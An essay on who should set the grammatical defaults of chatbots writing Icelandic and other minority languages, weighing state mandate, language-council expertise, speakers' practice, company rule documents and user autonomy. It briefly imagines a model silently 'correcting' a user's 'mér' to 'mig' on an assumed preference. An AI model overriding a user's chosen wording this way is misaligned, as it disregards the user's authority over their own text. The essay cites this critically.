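A rule can be good even if the people who made it had no right to impose it. Suppose OpenAI's engineers decided that ChatGPT should write *mig langar* in a letter to a ministry and the user's own form in a message to a friend. An Icelander could agree with this policy and still object that a few people in San Francisco had made the decision for the whole country.

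The state, the language council, the speakers, the company and the individual user can all claim a right to decide. Each claim is strong for some kinds of text and weak for others.

### The state's mandate

Icelanders elect Alþingi and can vote out a government whose language policy they dislike. They can't vote out OpenAI's board.

Political philosophers have mostly asked which languages a state should support. Will Kymlicka and Alan Patten, who edited *Language Rights and Political Theory* (2003), both argue that a state can stay out of religion but not out of language. It has to teach, legislate and answer the phone in some language, and its choice favours the people who already speak it. Since somebody has to choose, an elected parliament has a good claim to do so.

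In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs welcomes English as a shared second language because it lets people from different countries deal with each other. But he thinks people who always have to switch to somebody else's language have reason to feel looked down on. To remedy this, he would let each community make its language the public one in its own territory and expect newcomers to learn it.

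Both arguments would support Iceland in requiring chatbots sold there to work in Icelandic. They don't extend easily to pronoun case. A model has to write either *mig* or *mér*, so neither its developer nor a ministry can claim to be neutral. That doesn't mean the state should choose, since it usually isn't the one writing. Van Parijs's concern for esteem could even count against letting it choose. If Alþingi made every chatbot mark *mér langar* as an error, it would be telling many citizens that their Icelandic was second-rate.

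An elected government's mandate to set linguistic defaults is strongest for the state's own texts. A letter from the tax office is still the tax office's if a chatbot drafted it, and voters can hold a minister responsible for it. Parliament also decides what schools teach, so the education ministry can reasonably choose the norm for a model that marks schoolwork. But the mandate doesn't extend to how people word messages to their friends.

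### The council's expertise

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person has authority over others if they act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directions than by judging for themselves. For example, hikers crossing a glacier want to reach the other side alive, and a guide's instructions serve that aim better than their own guesses. The guide must decide on the basis of the hikers' reasons, and the hikers should follow the instructions instead of treating them as one more opinion to weigh.

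An authority can also help people coordinate when having an agreed answer matters more than which answer it is, as with spelling. Capitalizing *sól* ("sun") would do Icelandic no harm, but writers and readers benefit from having one rule, and the council drafts it.

For Raz, authority varies with the person and the subject. An expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government on the safety of drugs, although most people do. Similarly, a novelist who has thought about every case ending in a book has much less to gain from the council's advice than a foreign developer who can't read Icelandic. The council's claim to authority is therefore strongest over companies such as OpenAI, even though the law gives it no power over them.

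But council members don't have to be experts, and much of the standard is still unwritten. If OpenAI asked today which forms to use, the council could send its spelling rules and a sensible policy on tolerance, but it has no list of disputed forms with a recommendation for each.

Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, and choosing how to talk to a friend seems to be another.

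Some of the questions aren't linguistic. A linguist can measure how many officials think less of an applicant who writes *mér langar*. But it is a question of fairness whether a chatbot should help the applicant avoid that prejudice or help reduce it by using the form more often, and linguists should have no more say in that than anyone else.

### The speakers' practice

Icelandic needs its speakers, but not the council, to exist, and the speakers have to live with the result if chatbots change it. Ugwuanyi reads the quarrel over *delve* as a dispute about who may judge English. One person who replied to Paul Graham wrote that a word that is rare in American English isn't necessarily rare everywhere. On this view, Nigerians who learned *delve* at school can use it without an American investor's approval.

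*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* recommends that language communities govern the text collections that developers use and receive a share of the money their text helps to earn. The paper contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence online, with Icelandic, which has a remarkably large online presence for its number of speakers. If using a language gives people a right to shape its future, a Javanese speaker has as much right as an Icelander. But Iceland was able to send its president to American technology companies with an offer of clean text, so in practice whether developers listen to a community depends on more than how many speakers it has.

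The main difficulty is that speakers disagree and nobody represents them all. The same paper notes that "correct" Hindi usually means formal written Hindi, which leaves out Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English that millions speak. A community board of teachers and editors would probably choose formal Hindi too.

The speakers' claim is a better argument for accepting several forms than for letting the majority pick one. Only a minority of Icelanders choose the dative with *langa*, so *mig* would presumably win a vote on a single default, and the model would then use it even in the messages of people who say *mér*. Voters could also back a standard form that they rarely use themselves.

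### What the companies say

A company can argue that it should decide its model's linguistic defaults because it built the model, pays for it and is legally liable for it. Newspapers set their own house styles, and few people think they need the public's consent to do so. But a house style applies to one newspaper among several, while no other chatbot is as popular in Icelandic as ChatGPT. Liability adds little to the argument, because anyone is unlikely to sue over a model's choice of grammatical case.

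*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why OpenAI's models follow instructions instead of a view of what is good for society. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions deserved obedience, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The same restraint would be appropriate for Icelandic grammar, but most users give no instruction about case endings, so OpenAI can't leave the choice to them.

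OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions at five levels. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can set system rules. Developers' instructions come next, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which even a hint such as the user's tone can override. One guideline called for "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation" without specifying whose standard counts as correct. In Icelandic, a model could follow this guideline by using *mig langar* under the unwritten standard, or either form under the 1986 criterion.

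Two other rules in that version could lead to different replies to somebody who writes *mér langar*. Models were supposed to sound professional by default but to answer a very casual greeting casually. When speaking aloud, however, they weren't supposed to change their accent unless the user explicitly asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model broke this rule by suddenly describing Mount Everest in a Nepalese accent. The model should therefore adapt to *mér* unasked if it is a matter of tone, but wait for a request if it is more like an accent. It seems closer to an accent, at least for the model's own answers, since uninvited imitation can look like mockery.

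OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. A Japanese comparison of the old and new versions, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), adds that the company deliberately left many details of style to users' preferences.

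OpenAI also added a principle about following the social and professional norms of the setting. This favours *mig langar* in a letter to a ministry, but it doesn't determine which form to use in a message to a friend, where both are normal. Neither report mentions an official standard, a dictionary or a language council.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He quotes a new passage on the danger of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that silently changed *mér* to *mig* because it assumed the user would later be grateful would be doing this on a very small scale.

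Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also has layers. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its defaults within them, and users can adjust what those businesses leave open. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution deals at length with honesty, safety and judgement but sets no standard of spelling or grammar for any language. A school could therefore specify a norm in its instructions to Claude. Otherwise, it would get whatever norm Claude had picked up in training.

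OpenAI's 2025 document also argues that businesses should be allowed to set their own rules because those that restrict their users too much will lose customers in an open market. This argument is weak for linguistic norms, since few Icelanders would change chatbots over a pronoun, and competing chatbots may well use the same one.

### The user's autonomy

A person who sends a message under their own name has a strong claim to choose its words. The revised Model Spec supports this, according to 日本時事新聞. Models should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, so a user who once changes *mig* back to *mér* shouldn't have to do it again. They should also distinguish what a user said from what they inferred, so a single *mér* shouldn't lead to a reply full of slang. And they shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, so they shouldn't add a grammar lesson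 to every text message.

The user's claim to decide is weaker when they have no preference or, like many learners, don't know there is a choice. Other people also have to read the text. A patient who gets a hospital letter written by a chatbot has an interest in its wording but never saw the chatbot's settings.

A right to choose also means little if the model doesn't follow the choice. Ugwuanyi reports that the linguist Christian Mair has observed that ChatGPT often returns to American English after a user has told it to keep to British English. Models have far more British English than informal Icelandic to learn from, so they could easily be worse at following an instruction to write *mér*.

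### Speakers whom the usual claims leave out

Many Basque speakers live in France, where French is the only official language. The Basque government, which supported the Latxa models, has no mandate there. The Basque academy works on both sides of the border, so its expertise can give it a claim to set defaults where the government has none. The language and the user's own settings are better guides to the norm than the country on the user's account, which would give the wrong result for a Basque speaker in France or an Icelandic student in Copenhagen.

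Immigrants in Iceland who aren't citizens can't vote for Alþingi, and immigrants as a group have one of the 16 seats on the language council. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka argued that national minorities have a stronger claim than immigrants to run public institutions in their own language, partly because most immigrants chose to move. His argument concerns the languages that immigrants bring with them. Even if he is right, it isn't a reason to exclude them from decisions about chatbots' Icelandic, which many of them may rely on more than native speakers do.

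On Raz's account, learners have more reason than native speakers to accept the council's guidance, because they know less. But that guidance has to serve the learners' own reasons, such as wanting to learn one form first and to be told honestly which other forms Icelanders use. The council can hardly know what learners need without asking them.

A state that once suppressed a language has a much weaker claim to direct it. Norwegian schools pushed Sámi children to use Norwegian for generations, and Franco's regime kept Basque out of schools and public life. A democratic mandate is a poor justification for controlling the language of people whom the majority outvoted, and Franco's regime had no such mandate. Patten argues that a state should give a minority's language support comparable to what it gives the majority's. On that view, Norway would owe Sámi speakers money for language technology,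 but paying for it wouldn't entitle the government to choose the linguistic forms or to overrule those who object to generated text altogether.

The Basque academy began its unified standard while Franco was still in power, and the standard gained authority because writers and schools took it up. A standard could gain authority this way elsewhere, although people with painful memories of school may distrust anything new that corrects their language. Ugwuanyi quotes a Nigerian who recalled that teachers had flogged many of his generation for speaking their own languages. Others may want more correction than usual because their schools never taught them to write their own language. Such communities should decide how much guidance a model gives.

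### Governments and political words

In 2022 Russia told its media to call the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". A government could impose a word in a small language in the same way and call it language policy. Icelandic law, for example, uses the term *umsækjandi um alþjóðlega vernd*, "applicant for international protection", where many people say *hælisleitandi*, "asylum seeker". Unlike *mig* and *mér*, these terms can suggest different attitudes to the people concerned. A minister could require every chatbot to use one of them and call the other careless Icelandic.

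The government may choose the term for its own letters, but it has no comparable claim over a newspaper's article or a citizen's question. In those cases, the council's independence matters as much as its expertise. The Icelandic council's independence is partly protected because outside bodies nominate most of its members.

OpenAI's 2025 document limits how far the company will adapt ChatGPT to a particular country. Local versions may change guidelines but no higher rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception is large, because a government that wanted to control vocabulary could pass a law. OpenAI promises more transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local law, and Mowshowitz reports that the red-line principles, which contain these commitments, haven't changed. Users in such a country should therefore at least be able to find out that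 the government chose a word.

### Ways to share the decision

No claimant has a good case for setting the defaults for every kind of text, so it makes sense to divide the decision. The table compares four arrangements that companies could adopt without any new law.

| Arrangement | Claims it satisfies | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published style guide for each language | The council's, if it drafts the guide, and the state's, for its own texts | Speakers have no say unless somebody consults them |
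| Tests by the council and a panel of speakers | The council's and the speakers' | An individual may want something else |
| A style setting | The user's | Many people never change settings, and readers have no say |
| Notice before a default changes | The company's, while the others get a chance to object | Nobody outside the company can stop the change |

A style guide for Icelandic could be short. It would list the disputed forms, starting perhaps with Rögnvaldsson's ten, and state what the model writes for each in formal and informal text and why. The council could write it without being asked, because OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain and anybody can copy its format for an Icelandic supplement. The company wouldn't have to adopt the supplement, but it is asking the public where they disagree with the new version of the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook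 around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Icelandic ministries could also require suppliers to follow the guide in official texts, which would be a proper use of the state's mandate.

A model may not follow the guide written for it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit in which a model answers requests and a model judges whether the answers comply with a company's published rules. In the main analysis, the same model does both jobs, using its own developer's rules. This is a reasonable minimum, since a company's model ought to pass when it judges itself. But it would be too lenient for Icelandic, because a model that writes translationese may not notice it when judging.

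People should judge a model's language, and they could divide the work. A language council would check spelling and clear mistakes, which don't need a vote. A panel of ordinary speakers would consider disputed forms, saying which they would write themselves in a given situation and which a chatbot should write if it knew nothing about the user.

With 400 adults chosen at random, the margin of error for a percentage is at most about 5 points. If 80 of them were of foreign origin, in proportion to the population, the margin for that group would be about 11 points. The organisers should therefore recruit extra immigrants and weight the results. They should also publish the percentage who prefer each form. If 60 percent preferred *mig* in a text message and 40 percent preferred *mér*, the guide could make *mig* the default there, but it shouldn't let the model correct *mér*.

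A style setting could let users choose between standard Icelandic and Icelandic like their own. The chatbot should offer the choice when somebody first writes to it in Icelandic, since few people would look for it in a menu. Ugwuanyi describes one way to build such a setting, using adapters. These are small components that developers can swap in and out to tune a model to a dialect without retraining all of it. An adapter for informal Icelandic might not capture a difference as small as a case ending, so developers would have to test it before promising users the choice.

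OpenAI publishes changes to its rules. 日本時事新聞 counts eight versions of the Model Spec since May 2024 and mentions a public change log. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced the August 2026 update after the company had made it, so no one could object beforehand. New training text or new raters can also change a model's Icelandic without any change to the published rules.

Useful notice would therefore need to include a test. A month before a release, the company could run the same few hundred Icelandic requests through the old and new models and publish how often each wrote *mig*, *mér* and the other disputed forms. Such a test could have alerted Icelandic customers that Claude 4 wrote worse Icelandic than Claude 3.5. Companies under pressure from competitors won't delay a model for a few hundred thousand speakers, but they could keep the old one available to schools until the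 end of term.

The council and the panel will sometimes disagree. With *hlakka til*, "look forward to", the council would presumably recommend the standard *ég hlakka til*, while a panel might prefer *mig hlakkar til*, as participants in the 2005–07 survey did. The guide could then use the council's form in formal text, where readers expect it, and accept both elsewhere. Because the company trains the model, in practice it will decide borderline cases, such as whether an email to a child's teacher is formal. It should explain publicly whenever it departs from the advice of the council or the panel.
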